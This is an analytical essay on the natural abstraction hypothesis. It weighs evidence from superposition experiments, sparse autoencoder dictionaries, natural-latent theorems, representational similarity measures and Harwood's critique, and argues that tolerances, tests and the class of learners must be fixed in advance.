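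The features in that experiment were independent, however, and no task depended on two of them at once. Under those conditions even a linear learner would switch suddenly. Blends appeared when Elhage and colleagues linked the features. One of their experiments used six features in three pairs, with both members of a pair always active together. Very sparse features stayed separate. As the features became less sparse, the pairs progressively collapsed, and the network kept only the same 45-degree blend as before, (p + q)/√2, where p and q are the members of a pair. For two quantities with variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c, the principal component (the single linear summary that captures the most variance) lies at an angle θ given by tan 2θ = 2c/(v₁ − v₂). This angle changes smoothly with the data, as the earlier angle did with the goals.

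The geometry of superposition can also change gradually while the set of features stays the same. Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features in a pentagon steadily rarer. At first the pentagon stretched as the other directions moved towards the rare one. When the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed abruptly to two opposite pairs, and the network stopped representing the rare feature. Two networks on the same side of that threshold would have the same features at somewhat different angles, and the difference in angles alone might show up as divergence in a similarity score.

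Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the same model with 10,000 features, of which about 50 were active at a time. They made all the features equally frequent and equally important. Even so, narrow networks divided them into two groups, one with directions of ordinary length and one with directions of nearly zero length. As the width grew, the number of represented features rose continuously until every feature had a direction. Guo and colleagues calculate that the width this takes grows roughly as

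k ln(n/k),

where n is the number of features and k the average number active at once. For their main experiment the expression gives about 265, to be multiplied by a constant of order one, so full representation needs far fewer than 10,000 dimensions.

Each feature was therefore either kept or dropped almost entirely, while the total changed smoothly. Nothing in the data distinguished one feature from another, so only chance could determine which ones a narrow network dropped, and two narrow networks could keep quite different subsets. When some features were moderately more frequent than others, networks were more likely to keep them, which should make the subsets more alike.

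These experiments test whether a learner keeps discrete features apart when the data consist of them. They can't show that the world consists of such features, because the experimenters built them into the data. Sparse, independent features mostly stay separate or disappear, while dense, linked ones tend to blend.

### Restricting the claim to capable learners

The remaining defence is that blends occur only in learners too weak to matter. In the two-quantity example, a second dimension was enough to remove the disagreement. But a learner with a thousand dimensions in a world with more than a thousand useful quantities still cannot give each quantity its own dimension, and blends may reappear among the least useful things it represents.

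Defenders have also claimed more than this reply allows. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the hypothesis, argues that learners share abstractions only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. In the discussion below the essay, one defender restated the subset claim for weaker learners, but added that the hypothesis makes nontrivial predictions even about them, because "we don't expect to find agents e.g. using a continuum of abstractions". Anyone who dismisses blends in weak learners gives up that prediction. The remaining claim is about learners with spare capacity, and it does little to explain the small networks that the appeal to capacity was supposed to account for.

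The same essay gives a clear example of rival abstractions in a thought experiment. Two learners play a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. Each can see the whole grid and flip one pixel at a time, but is limited to a short program. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, so it should come to divide the grid into top and bottom. The other scores points for black pixels in the central four-by-four square and white pixels around the rim, so it should come to divide the grid into centre and rim. Knowing a pixel's category in one scheme gives no information about its category in the other, because eight of the 18 pixels in each half are central.

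One reader replied that if both learners played on the same board, each would have to predict the other's moves, so all four categories would be useful to both. The rival abstractions would then be two subsets of one shared set. This works here because there are only two scoring rules. But there are about 34 billion ways to divide 36 pixels into two groups, and each suits some scoring rule. A defender of the hypothesis could accommodate every rival by adding any division that some learner finds useful, but the shared set would no longer be small.

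The better answer is that the game is too narrow. The defender quoted above accepted that one of the most canonical ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to find that learners with different goals don't converge, provided the goals require fairly general abilities and the learners achieve them. Scoring points on a 36-pixel grid hardly requires general abilities. Human navigation comes closer. A participant in the 2021 discussion described how traditional Polynesian sailors follow a voyage by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, and the sailors had great difficulty with maps drawn from above. Both groups were highly capable and were thinking about the same sea, but neither had arrived at the other's concepts unprompted. They did eventually work out what the other was doing, as we would expect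 from claim 1c.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers looking for abstractions inside a real network have no list of the right answers. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary. Each entry, usually called a latent, is a direction in activation space, and many entries respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a phrase. A penalty discourages the autoencoder from using many entries at once. The researcher chooses the number of entries in the dictionary.

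In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features, as some researchers had hoped. They defined canonical units as a set that is unique, complete and made of parts that don't divide further. They trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 dictionary entries, on the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, so any differences between the dictionaries came from the autoencoders.

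Their first method, stitching, moves entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the smaller autoencoder then reconstructs the activations better, the entry contains something the autoencoder lacked, and if it does worse, the entry duplicates something already there. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues instead counted an entry as new if the cosine of its angle with every entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 (the cosine is 1 for entries in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones).

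By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. Adding them to the smaller autoencoder reduced its squared error by almost 10 per cent. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this entry was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose by 0.59 and the larger one's by 0.29. The new entries are abstractions missing from the smaller dictionary, which the subset claim permits.

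The other 879 entries resembled something in the smaller dictionary. Some were near-copies, while others were narrower entries that had split from a broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier example in which one entry for base64-encoded text became three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. This also fits the subset claim, because the smaller dictionary had merged what the larger one separated.

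A third group of entries in the larger dictionary fits less well. Each resembled several entries in the smaller dictionary, as though the larger autoencoder had combined them. Leask and colleagues explain how the penalty could cause this. Suppose the data consist of circles, squares and triangles in red, green or blue. A dictionary with six entries can have one for each shape and one for each colour, but it needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for every combination, so it needs only one. The penalty favours the second dictionary, although it has no entry for "blue" or for "square". Extra capacity would then cause the larger learner to lack abstractions that the smaller one has.

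The penalty can also leave gaps in a general entry, an effect known as feature absorption. For example, a dictionary might have one entry for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". The autoencoder can activate one fewer entry on "short" if the specific entry also represents the first letter and the general entry stays inactive. The general entry then covers words that begin with S, except "short". A researcher who examined only that entry might mistake this gap in the dictionary for an oddity in the model's concept of the letter.

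To test how far large dictionaries consist of combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-autoencoder on the entries of the 49,152-entry dictionary. It had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to describe each original entry. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini picked the original entry from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The parts also resembled the entries of ordinary dictionaries about the size of the meta-autoencoder's.

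So the large dictionary's entries could often be divided, but only partly. The meta-autoencoder explained 55 per cent of the variance in their directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. This is compatible with "scientist" and "Einstein" being separate abstractions.

None of the eight sizes was canonical, because the smaller dictionaries were incomplete and many entries in the larger ones were not basic. Reconstruction error was still falling at the largest size, from 1.21 with 49,152 entries to 1.14 with 98,304, so there was no sign that the autoencoder had found everything. When Leask and colleagues used single entries to detect known properties, such as the sentiment of a review, the best size depended on the property. They studied only two language models (the other was Google's Gemma 2 2B) and did not test the very largest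 dictionaries, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

This is a real problem for the idea of a small stock of abstractions that anyone could list, and a smaller one for the hypothesis itself. At least some of the combinations come from the penalty used to train autoencoders rather than from the world. Leask and colleagues also found a result that favours the hypothesis. When they compared dictionaries of the same size, 94 per cent of the entries had a counterpart. If an autoencoder could settle anywhere along a continuum, we might expect its results to be less repeatable, unless the same data and penalty pushed it to the same place every time.

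But the matching rule is too loose to settle the question of discreteness. Its threshold for GPT-2 Small, a cosine of 0.7, corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space that large would be almost perpendicular, so a match at this level is very unlikely to be chance. However, the summaries that suited a = 1 and a = 4 in the two-quantity example are only 28 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.88, so Leask and colleagues' rule would count them as the same entry. For Gemma they lowered the threshold to 0.4, or about 66 degrees. A continuous range of blends could exist within these tolerances without being detected.

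## How much difference "approximately" allows

The similarity Leask and colleagues found between their dictionaries depended on the threshold they set for a match, and the natural abstraction hypothesis has the same problem. Wentworth claimed in 2021 that learners use approximately the same summaries, but he did not specify a measure of the difference between two summaries or a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as the same. Until someone specifies both, no observation can contradict his claim. Wentworth has since developed theorems with David Lorell that measure the difference in bits. Researchers who compare real networks use other measures, which can lead them to the opposite conclusion.

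### Natural latents and their errors

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and make identical predictions about them. Each learner explains what the parts have in common with a latent variable, which it infers rather than observes. (The entries in an autoencoder's dictionary share the name but are a different thing.) A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions, each with an error measured in bits:

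- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. The error ε_med is an upper limit on I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information that the parts still share.
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ. The error ε_red is an upper limit on H(Λ | X₁) and on H(Λ | X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one part.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close to meeting both. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and two distant chunks have almost nothing else in common.

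Now suppose that Bob's latent, Λ_B, satisfies mediation and Alice's latent, Λ_A, satisfies redundancy. The theorem limits how uncertain someone who knows Bob's latent can be about Alice's:

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the bound in a few lines. In the two-part case, X₁ carries at most ε_med bits about X₂ given Λ_B. Alice's latent is a function of X₂ apart from an uncertainty of ε_red, so X₁ carries at most ε_med + ε_red bits about her latent. Once X₁ is also known, at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about her latent remain. Adding these two amounts gives the bound of ε_med + 2ε_red.

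If both errors are zero, Bob's latent determines Alice's. Bob may know much more than Alice, so her latent need not determine his unless his is natural too. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice is guaranteed that Bob's latent determines hers only if hers is natural. This is because Bob could use all of X₁ as his latent, and Alice's would then have to be recoverable from X₁ alone.

This fits the subset claim quite well. Every learner that fully explains the connection between the two parts has the natural latent, whatever else it has. But a learner with too little capacity to explain the connection has a large mediation error, and the guarantee weakens by that amount.

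### Putting numbers into the bound

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches. The majority in the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, so their best guess is wrong at most 6 per cent of the time.

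With batches of five flips, the redundancy error rises to 0.67 bits and the bound to 1.34. Stating the majority outright takes only one bit, so the bound has become useless. (In this example the first batch fixes its own majority exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and a more careful count halves both bounds.)

The bound also grows with the number of parts. If Carol rolled a die 1,000 times and treated each roll as a separate part, she would get a poor guarantee about the die's bias. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other.

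Requiring exact natural latents does not avoid these errors because, as *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* explains, most pairs of variables have none. According to *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, one per cent of noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent.

Some tolerance is therefore unavoidable, but a loose one can make the hypothesis trivial. Suppose two sensors report whether a gear is turning, each answer is equally likely, and the sensors disagree 10 per cent of the time. Alice's latent is the first sensor's report. It mediates perfectly, and the larger of its two redundancy errors is 0.47 bits. Bob's latent is empty, so he has no concept of whether the gear is turning. His latent is perfectly redundant, because either sensor's report is enough to determine it, and its mediation error is 0.53 bits.

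With a tolerance of 0.6 bits for each condition, both latents count as approximately natural. A defender could then say that Alice and Bob each have an approximately natural concept, although Bob has none. The theorem permits this because, with the two redundancy errors counted separately, its bound on the uncertainty about Alice's latent is 0.53 + 0 + 0.47 = 1 bit, which is the latent's full entropy. With a tolerance of 0.5 bits, only Alice's latent would pass.

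### Predictions that are only nearly the same

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob predict X₁ and X₂ identically, which two trained networks never quite do. Nearly identical predictions don't guarantee nearly identical natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell themselves give a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

A random million-bit message, X₁, enters a channel, and a million bits, X₂, come out. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies the message. Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, which is the average amount of evidence that an observation provides for one set of predictions over the other, is about 50 bits, which is small compared with the two million bits observed. But Alice's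 natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty, so their latents differ by a million bits. The latents' errors are also tiny, with a mediation error of about a billionth of a bit for Bob's.

One reader doubted that this was a defect, because a few bits of evidence sometimes should change a learner's concepts completely. For example, a short paper with a decisive experiment can change how a neuroscientist models the entire brain. This is a good reason to expect the latents to differ in such cases, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. We still can't infer from a small divergence in predictions that two learners share their concepts.

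Wentworth and Lorell considered using another measure of closeness because, intuitively, Alice and Bob expect very different things. They also found that one way of constructing natural latents gives a bound when predictions differ, but the bound grows with the number of variables, and they called it mediocre. In the LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents*, a participant acknowledged that the main theorem is still not robust when agents only approximately agree about the observations.

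### Equal information in different forms

Even a difference of zero bits leaves room for divergence. The one-way permutation that Chan, Lang and Jenner used against information-theoretic definitions shows how much. Suppose that one learner represents six inputs by the numbers x = 1 to 6 and another represents them by the remainder when 3ˣ is divided by 7:

| First learner | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
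|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second learner | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Each number occurs once in each row, so either representation determines the other and the conditional entropy is zero in both directions. The correlation between the rows is only −0.09. With six inputs, anyone can translate by looking at the table. If a suitable prime with hundreds of digits replaces 7, computing the second row from the first is still quick, but nobody knows a feasible way to reverse the computation, even though under the theorem these learners would still have exactly the same latent.

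Chan, Lang and Jenner's other example concerns how to divide the world into parts. Two particles are on a line, either both near +10 or both near −10, and each varies independently around that point with a standard deviation of 1. If X₁ and X₂ are the particles' positions, the side they are on is very nearly a perfect natural latent. We can tell the side from either position, and once we know the side, the positions are independent.

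We could also describe the particles by their centre of mass, (x₁ + x₂)/2, and their separation, x₁ − x₂. If the variation is normally distributed, these two quantities are independent, so the separation carries no information about the side, and the only natural latent is an empty one. Each description can be computed from the other, but only the one that uses the individual positions contains a shared bit.

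Wentworth replied that physics favours some divisions over others. He argued that because influences are local, it is natural to divide the world into patches of space and time, and strange to use variables that mix distant patches. Chan, Lang and Jenner were not convinced, because physicists use centres of mass all the time, and these can combine distant patches. Locality probably settles many everyday cases, but it helps less in comparing a language model with a vision model, since it gives no obvious way to match words with pixels.

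### Two similarity scores that disagree

Two common scores for representational similarity can give opposite answers about the same networks.

To compute mutual nearest neighbours, a researcher lists the k inputs whose activations are closest to each input's own in the first network, then does the same in the second. The score is the share of neighbours that appear on both lists, averaged over all inputs, and ranges from 0 to 1.

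Centred kernel alignment compares the strength of every relation instead. In its linear form, the researcher:

1. subtracts the average activation from each network's activations;
2. multiplies the activations for every pair of inputs together and adds up the products, which gives one table of similarities for each network, K and L;
3. computes Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²), where each sum covers all pairs of inputs.

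This score also runs from 0 to 1. If each network represents each input by a single number, the score equals the squared correlation between the two lists of numbers.

Suppose that three networks represent four photographs by one number each:

| | Oak | Birch | Rose | Gear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Network B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| Network C | 0 | 5 | 11 | 18 |

The oak's nearest neighbour is the birch in A and the rose in B. The other three photographs also have different nearest neighbours in the two networks, so with k = 1 the mutual-neighbour score for A and B is 0. The score for A and C is 1, because every photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both.

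Centred kernel alignment first subtracts the averages, which turns A into −6, −5, −3, 14 and B into −6, −3, −5, 14. The score for A and B is (262/266)² ≈ 0.97. For A and C it is 194²/(266 × 181) ≈ 0.78. The conditional entropy is zero for both pairs, since every network gives each photograph a different number.

| | Difference in information | Centred kernel alignment | Mutual nearest neighbours |
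|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 bits | 0.97 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 bits | 0.78 | 1 |

So, depending on the measure, all three networks are the same, or only B resembles A, or only C does. Centred kernel alignment depends mostly on the large gap between the gear and the plants, so B's swap of the birch and the rose barely affects it. Mutual nearest neighbours ignores the size of the gaps, so it doesn't detect that C has almost lost the distinction between plants and gears. A defender of the hypothesis who had seen both scores could choose whichever made a given pair look more similar.

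### Tightening the tolerance

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) varied the tolerance systematically. Under that hypothesis, increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. The researchers compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, using 1,024 images with matching text from Wikipedia. For each of the 204 pairs, they took the best match between any two layers and corrected the score for chance.

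They began with mutual nearest neighbours, with k = 10, and then also required the distances between shared neighbours to agree. If two inputs are neighbours in both networks, at distances D_X and D_Y, the pair no longer counts as 1 but as

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ).

The distances are relative to a typical large distance in each network, so a difference in overall scale has little effect. If the distances differ by 10 per cent, the pair counts as 0.91 when the tolerance, τ, is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01. Networks A and C had a perfect score, but it would drop to about 0.28 at τ = 1 and to almost zero at τ = 0.1.

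You and colleagues also measured whether larger language models resembled the vision models more closely. They did this with a rank correlation between capacity, meaning the number of parameters, and similarity:

| Tolerance (τ) | Mean similarity, relative to neighbours alone | Mean correlation with language-model capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours alone | 100% | 0.913 |
| 1 | 85.6% | 0.735 |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 0.376 |
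| 0.01 | 5.8% | 0.269 |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.351 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.293 |

The middle column had to fall, because every weight is at most 1 and a smaller τ makes every weight smaller unless the distances agree perfectly. The right-hand column could have stayed the same, because a rank correlation depends only on order. If three models of increasing size score 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and a stricter tolerance divides each score by ten, the order is unchanged and the correlation is still 1. It falls only if some larger models lose proportionally more and drop below smaller ones. In the experiments by You and colleagues, larger language models matched vision models better on which inputs are neighbours, but their advantage was much less consistent once the distances had to match as well.

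Each correlation in the table is an average of 51 correlations, each computed within one family of language models against one vision model. These individual correlations are crude because each family has only three to five members. You et al. therefore tested the fall in the average, from 0.735 at τ = 1 to 0.293 at τ = 0.0001, by reassigning the model sizes within each family in all 17,280 possible ways. Only about 1.6 per cent of these assignments produced a fall at least as large.

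Noise could explain part of the fall in correlation. At the strictest tolerance, the scores are less than a thousandth of their original size, and random variation in such small scores would scramble the order of the models. But most of the fall had already happened at τ = 0.1, where the average score was still 39 per cent of the original and all 204 pairs were clearly more similar than chance. At smaller values of τ, the correlation moves up and down without a clear trend, and I would give those differences little weight.

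You and colleagues found the same pattern with a score that covers the whole set of inputs instead of small neighbourhoods. The score takes each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs, and counts the links that two networks' trees share. Networks A and B share one link of three, between the birch and the rose, while A and C share all three. The correlation with language-model capacity fell from 0.645 at τ = 1 to 0.128 at τ = 0.0001. The similarity scores also shrank in much the same way when the researchers compared cosines instead of distances, and when they compared video models with text models.

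Whether this counts against the natural abstraction hypothesis depends on what a shared abstraction has to preserve. For a category such as "tree", a defender can reasonably require only that learners agree on which things are close together. In Wentworth's picture of six clusters, learners have to agree on which points belong together, but not on the exact distances between clusters. For a quantity such as temperature, the spacing is much of the content, so two learners that agree only on which temperatures are close together have less in common. The 2021 statement covers both kinds of concept and doesn't say which standard applies.

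### Setting the tolerance before the comparison

One way to choose a tolerance is to limit how much a learner's error may rise when it uses another learner's summary instead of its own. In the earlier example with two quantities, switching to the 45-degree summary would raise the error by about 9 per cent for the learner that gave x a weight of 2, and by 47 per cent for the learner that gave it a weight of 4. A researcher who decided in advance to accept a rise of 10 per cent would count the first learner's summary as approximately the same as the 45-degree one, and the second learner's as different.

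Ten per cent is still a choice, and a different purpose might justify 1 per cent or 30. The researcher needs to name the inputs, the measure and the tolerance before seeing the result, because a tolerance chosen afterwards can be made loose enough to count any two learners that differ by a finite amount as the same. A critic can misuse the same freedom by choosing a tolerance so strict that almost any two networks fail.

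## Which learners "a wide variety of architectures" covers

Besides fixing a tolerance in advance for when two learners count as agreeing, the hypothesis has to specify which learners should agree. Wentworth's 2021 statement covers "a wide variety of cognitive architectures", but if nobody specifies which ones, a defender can exclude any learner that disagrees. One reader of Chan, Lang and Jenner's 2023 analysis objected that whenever two systems failed to share an abstraction, anyone could reply that the claim was only about most systems.

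In the discussion of his 2021 statement, Wentworth wrote that he was unsure which intelligent systems his claim of convergence applied to, but that he wasn't claiming it for all of them. He thought the answer had something to do with limited computation and with evolution, in a sense broad enough to include stochastic gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, changes a network in many small steps that tend to reduce its error.

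The hypothesis therefore covers learners partly because their computation is limited. A learner with unlimited computing power could follow every atom in a gearbox and would not need the concept of a gear. So a defender of the hypothesis can't exclude a network for having limited capacity, and can use that limit only to help explain which abstractions the network has.

### Learners that stop at the first solution

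By March 2023, Wentworth had a more definite hypothesis, which Chan, Lang and Jenner gave in *Natural Abstractions* as "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". They added that the exact class was not yet clear. On a natural reading, a distributed system has many simple parts that each respond to limited information, like the neurons in a brain. A selection pressure is local if it works through small changes, as evolution and gradient descent do. The hypothesis would cover brains and trained networks but not hand-written programs.

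The same phrase appears in a reply to *Take 5* (2022), a LessWrong post in which Charlie Steiner objects that learners may be too "lazy" to acquire all the abstractions they could use. Once a network has learned one way to solve a problem, learning a second doesn't improve its score, so training does little to produce one. Steiner relates this to an effect called gradient starvation.

Suppose that a network has to tell oaks from roses, and that either bark or petals would be enough. A standard measure of error for such a task is

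L = ln(1 + e^−m),

where m is how strongly the network favours the right answer, added up over the evidence from bark and from petals. The pressure to increase m is 1/(1 + e^m). It starts at 0.5, when m is 0. If the network learns about bark first and this raises m to 5, the pressure falls to 0.0067, about a seventy-fifth of what it was. The network then learns almost nothing about petals, although it has room for them and has seen plenty. A second network with different starting weights might learn about petals and neglect bark.

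The subset claim permits this, since each network lacks something the other has. Training the first network on pictures in which the bark is hidden would probably make it learn about petals. Adding parameters would not, so a defender would be wrong to attribute the difference to limited capacity.

Steiner distinguishes abstractions that are useful to many learners from vital ones, without which a learner can't do certain tasks. Networks always have an incentive to learn the vital ones, and low error shows that they have. He suspects the vital ones are basic concepts like "discrete object", and he expects both people and networks to miss a sizeable fraction of the merely useful ones. The reply to his post places natural abstractions between these two categories. Local search must be able to reach them, which excludes some useful abstractions, but a learner might still manage without them.

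Wentworth's phrase does limit which learners count, because we can find out how a learner came about without examining its concepts. But it still covers many learners. Evolution also produced spiders by small changes, for example, and nobody expects a spider to have most human concepts.

### Harwood's four provisos

In *Abstractions are not Natural* (November 2024), Alfred Harwood asked when two systems having different abstractions would refute the hypothesis. He considered four ways learners can differ, and in each case expected a defender to excuse the result.

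Harwood's first example is two systems that have the same goals and explore the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera that is otherwise identical. If only the first acquires a concept of blue, the camera is the obvious explanation. He suspects that, for any abstraction, one could build a system whose senses keep it from forming that abstraction.

The second difference is in the environment. A person on North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have almost no contact with the outside world, probably has no concept of a laptop. That would count against the hypothesis only if he still lacked the concept after moving to a city and working as a programmer, using a laptop for ten hours a day.

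Harwood illustrated differences in constraints with the first version of his six-by-six pixel game, which rewards black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. A program can play perfectly without an abstraction by storing an instruction for each colour of each pixel, which takes 72 instructions. If training penalises long programs, we should instead expect one that plays perfectly by dividing the pixels into a top half and a bottom half. This abstraction reduces the program to four instructions plus a definition of the halves.

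A learner's capacity can also be too limited for it to form an abstraction. A tarantula could be exposed to any amount of information about Bulgaria without acquiring a good concept of the country, because its nervous system can't support one. Together with the game example, this suggests that the hypothesis applies to a middle range of learners, which have too little capacity to do without abstractions but enough to hold them. Nobody has said where that range begins or ends.

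Finally, learners differ in their goals. Honeybees dance to tell other bees where to find flowers, and people do not acquire the bees' concept of this dance by default. A defender of the hypothesis might answer that people can easily learn it from a description. Harwood replied that they do so only if they set out to understand bees, and that even then it took researchers years. One of his readers objected that people already have concepts of dancing, communication, location and food from other sources. This is good evidence that people can learn the bees' concept, but not that bees and people converge without trying.

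Bees also differ from people in their senses and brains, so Harwood returned to the grid and used the second version of the game, in which the top-and-bottom learner and the centre-and-rim learner differ only in their scoring rules.

Harwood thinks adding all four provisos brings the hypothesis dangerously close to what he calls the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, the claim that systems converge if they are identical.

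But not all of his examples require a proviso. The system with the black-and-white camera, the islander and the tarantula are each missing an abstraction, which the subset claim already permits. The program with 72 instructions has kept all the detail and could work out the top half from it. These four examples show that the subset claim is very permissive. Only the fifth example, the learners with different scoring rules, challenges the claim, because those learners have rival abstractions.

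Harwood also considered falling back on the weaker claim that some natural abstractions exist. He said that, if he felt combative, he would offer to build a system that lacked whichever abstraction a defender named. Readers proposed the counting numbers, the difference between full and empty, and the concept of food. For each of these, he could no doubt build a system that lacks it, but this would show only that no abstraction is universal, and the hypothesis doesn't claim that any is.

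Another possible solution is to measure how different two learners are. Alex Altair, who had discussed the idea with Harwood, suggested that small changes in a learner's goals might change its abstractions only minimally, while a large change in its abstractions would require exponentially different goals. This is compatible with the discreteness claim if a small change means gaining or losing a few whole abstractions, but not if every abstraction shifts a little, as the best summary did in the two-quantity example when one weight rose from 1 to 2.

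### Which provisos a defender accepts

A defender answered Harwood in the comments and accepted only one of the four provisos outright:

| Must learners have similar… | Harwood's reconstruction | The defender's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Senses? | Yes | No, but the more they differ, the more capable the learners must be |
| Environments? | Yes | Yes, mostly |
| Constraints? | Yes | No, if the learners achieve fairly general-purpose capabilities |
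| Goals? | Yes | No, on the same condition |

The defender pointed out that people can't see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, yet all of these became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Another reader mentioned Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but learned to speak by using her other senses. Keller had help from people who already had the concepts, so her case shows that someone with a different set of senses can learn them, but not that she would have found them alone. The black-and-white camera is also less of an obstacle than it looks, because a sufficiently capable system could hold coloured filters in front of it and measure how much light gets through.

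On constraints and goals, the defender accepted that a lack of convergence among generally capable learners would falsify the hypothesis. One reason to expect convergence is that the same summary is useful for many purposes, as with the gear's rotation. A participant in the 2024 discussion similarly argued that a small number of levers control the world's long-term condition, so learners with quite different long-term goals will want to understand and control the same ones.

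Harwood then checked his understanding with an extreme case, an agent that wants particular atoms in particular places. He took the claim to be that even this agent would end up with the natural abstractions, because it would fail without them. The defender agreed with nearly all of this, but said that an agent could do without natural abstractions if it had exponentially more computing power, to simulate the world at the quantum level, or an enormous amount of data to learn from. A later commenter wrote that reasoning in full detail is correct but takes a lot of computation, while reasoning with an abstraction that doesn't match the world gives wrong predictions. The commenter concluded that reasoning that is both correct and efficient has to use natural abstractions.

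The grid is too small for this difference in memory use to matter, since 72 instructions are easy to store. If the right move depended on the colours of all 36 pixels as well as on the cursor's position, a complete table would need 2³⁶ × 36 entries, or about 2.5 trillion. A learner with limited memory would then have to find some structure in the game or play badly.

The one proviso the defender accepted is less clear than it seems, because people disagree about what counts as part of the environment. A reader of *Abstractions are not Natural* pointed out that if the environment is only the grid, none of Harwood's four regions is a natural abstraction, since they come from the scoring rules. If it includes the scoring rule, top and bottom are natural for one learner, and centre and rim for the other. But then two learners with different goals are never in the same environment, so requiring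 the same environment brings back the proviso about goals. To keep the promised test, a defender has to leave each learner's goals out of its environment.

Some concepts are about the learner itself. The same reader quoted AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI system, but did not expect it to share a concept like "easy to understand", because easiness isn't in the environment. On this view, the hypothesis could hold for physics and chemistry but fail for the concepts learners use to think about their own abilities.

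### Measuring capability without looking at abstractions

The capability condition could make the hypothesis true by definition. The defender wrote that full generality requires the ability to use nearly all the natural abstractions in an environment. If a defender infers from two learners' divergence alone that one of them isn't generally capable, no pair of learners could count against the hypothesis, because every learner without the expected abstractions would fail the condition.

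To avoid this, researchers have to judge a learner's capability by what it achieves and the resources it uses, before they look at its representations. A single score may not be enough, since both programs in the first version of the game get all 36 points. A harder test, such as playing on an eight-by-eight grid without further training, would separate them. The program with 72 instructions would have none for the 28 new pixels, while a program that works out where the middle of the grid is would still play perfectly. Researchers could then exclude the 72-instruction program for its poor performance, without asking whether it has a concept of the top half.

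However, the choice of tests can bring the circularity back. In the second version of the game, the learner that divides the grid into top and bottom finishes with 18 black pixels above 18 white ones. This grid scores 36 points under that learner's own rule but 18 under the other learner's rule, because only the eight central pixels in the top half and the ten rim pixels in the bottom half have the right colour. A random grid would also score 18 on average. Likewise, the other learner's grid scores 36 under its own rule and 18 under the top-and-bottom rule. A researcher who tested general ability with the top-and-bottom rule would therefore dismiss the other learner as incapable and discard the only evidence of divergence.

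The tests therefore need to be broad, and researchers shouldn't choose them based on the abstractions they expect to find. This is difficult in practice because people write most tests of general ability, often in human language, and the systems that pass them have usually learned from large amounts of human writing. Since these systems share our writing as well as our physical environment, finding human concepts in them is weaker evidence that the world itself favours those concepts.

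Steiner's objection also holds if capability is measured by a narrow test, since the bark network and the petal network would both score perfectly at telling oaks from roses. A broader test, with pictures that hide the bark or the petals, would reveal both networks' shortcuts, and training on such pictures would push them towards the same two concepts. This is a reason to expect more agreement among capable learners, because the more different things a learner has to do well, the fewer shortcuts will work for all of them.

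The condition makes the hypothesis testable if researchers fix the tests, the pass mark and the permitted resources in advance. Two learners would then count against the hypothesis if they passed using similar resources but their abstractions could not all belong to one small set. A defender could not dismiss them by pointing to their goals or size. Raising the pass mark afterwards would let defenders excuse such counterexamples again.

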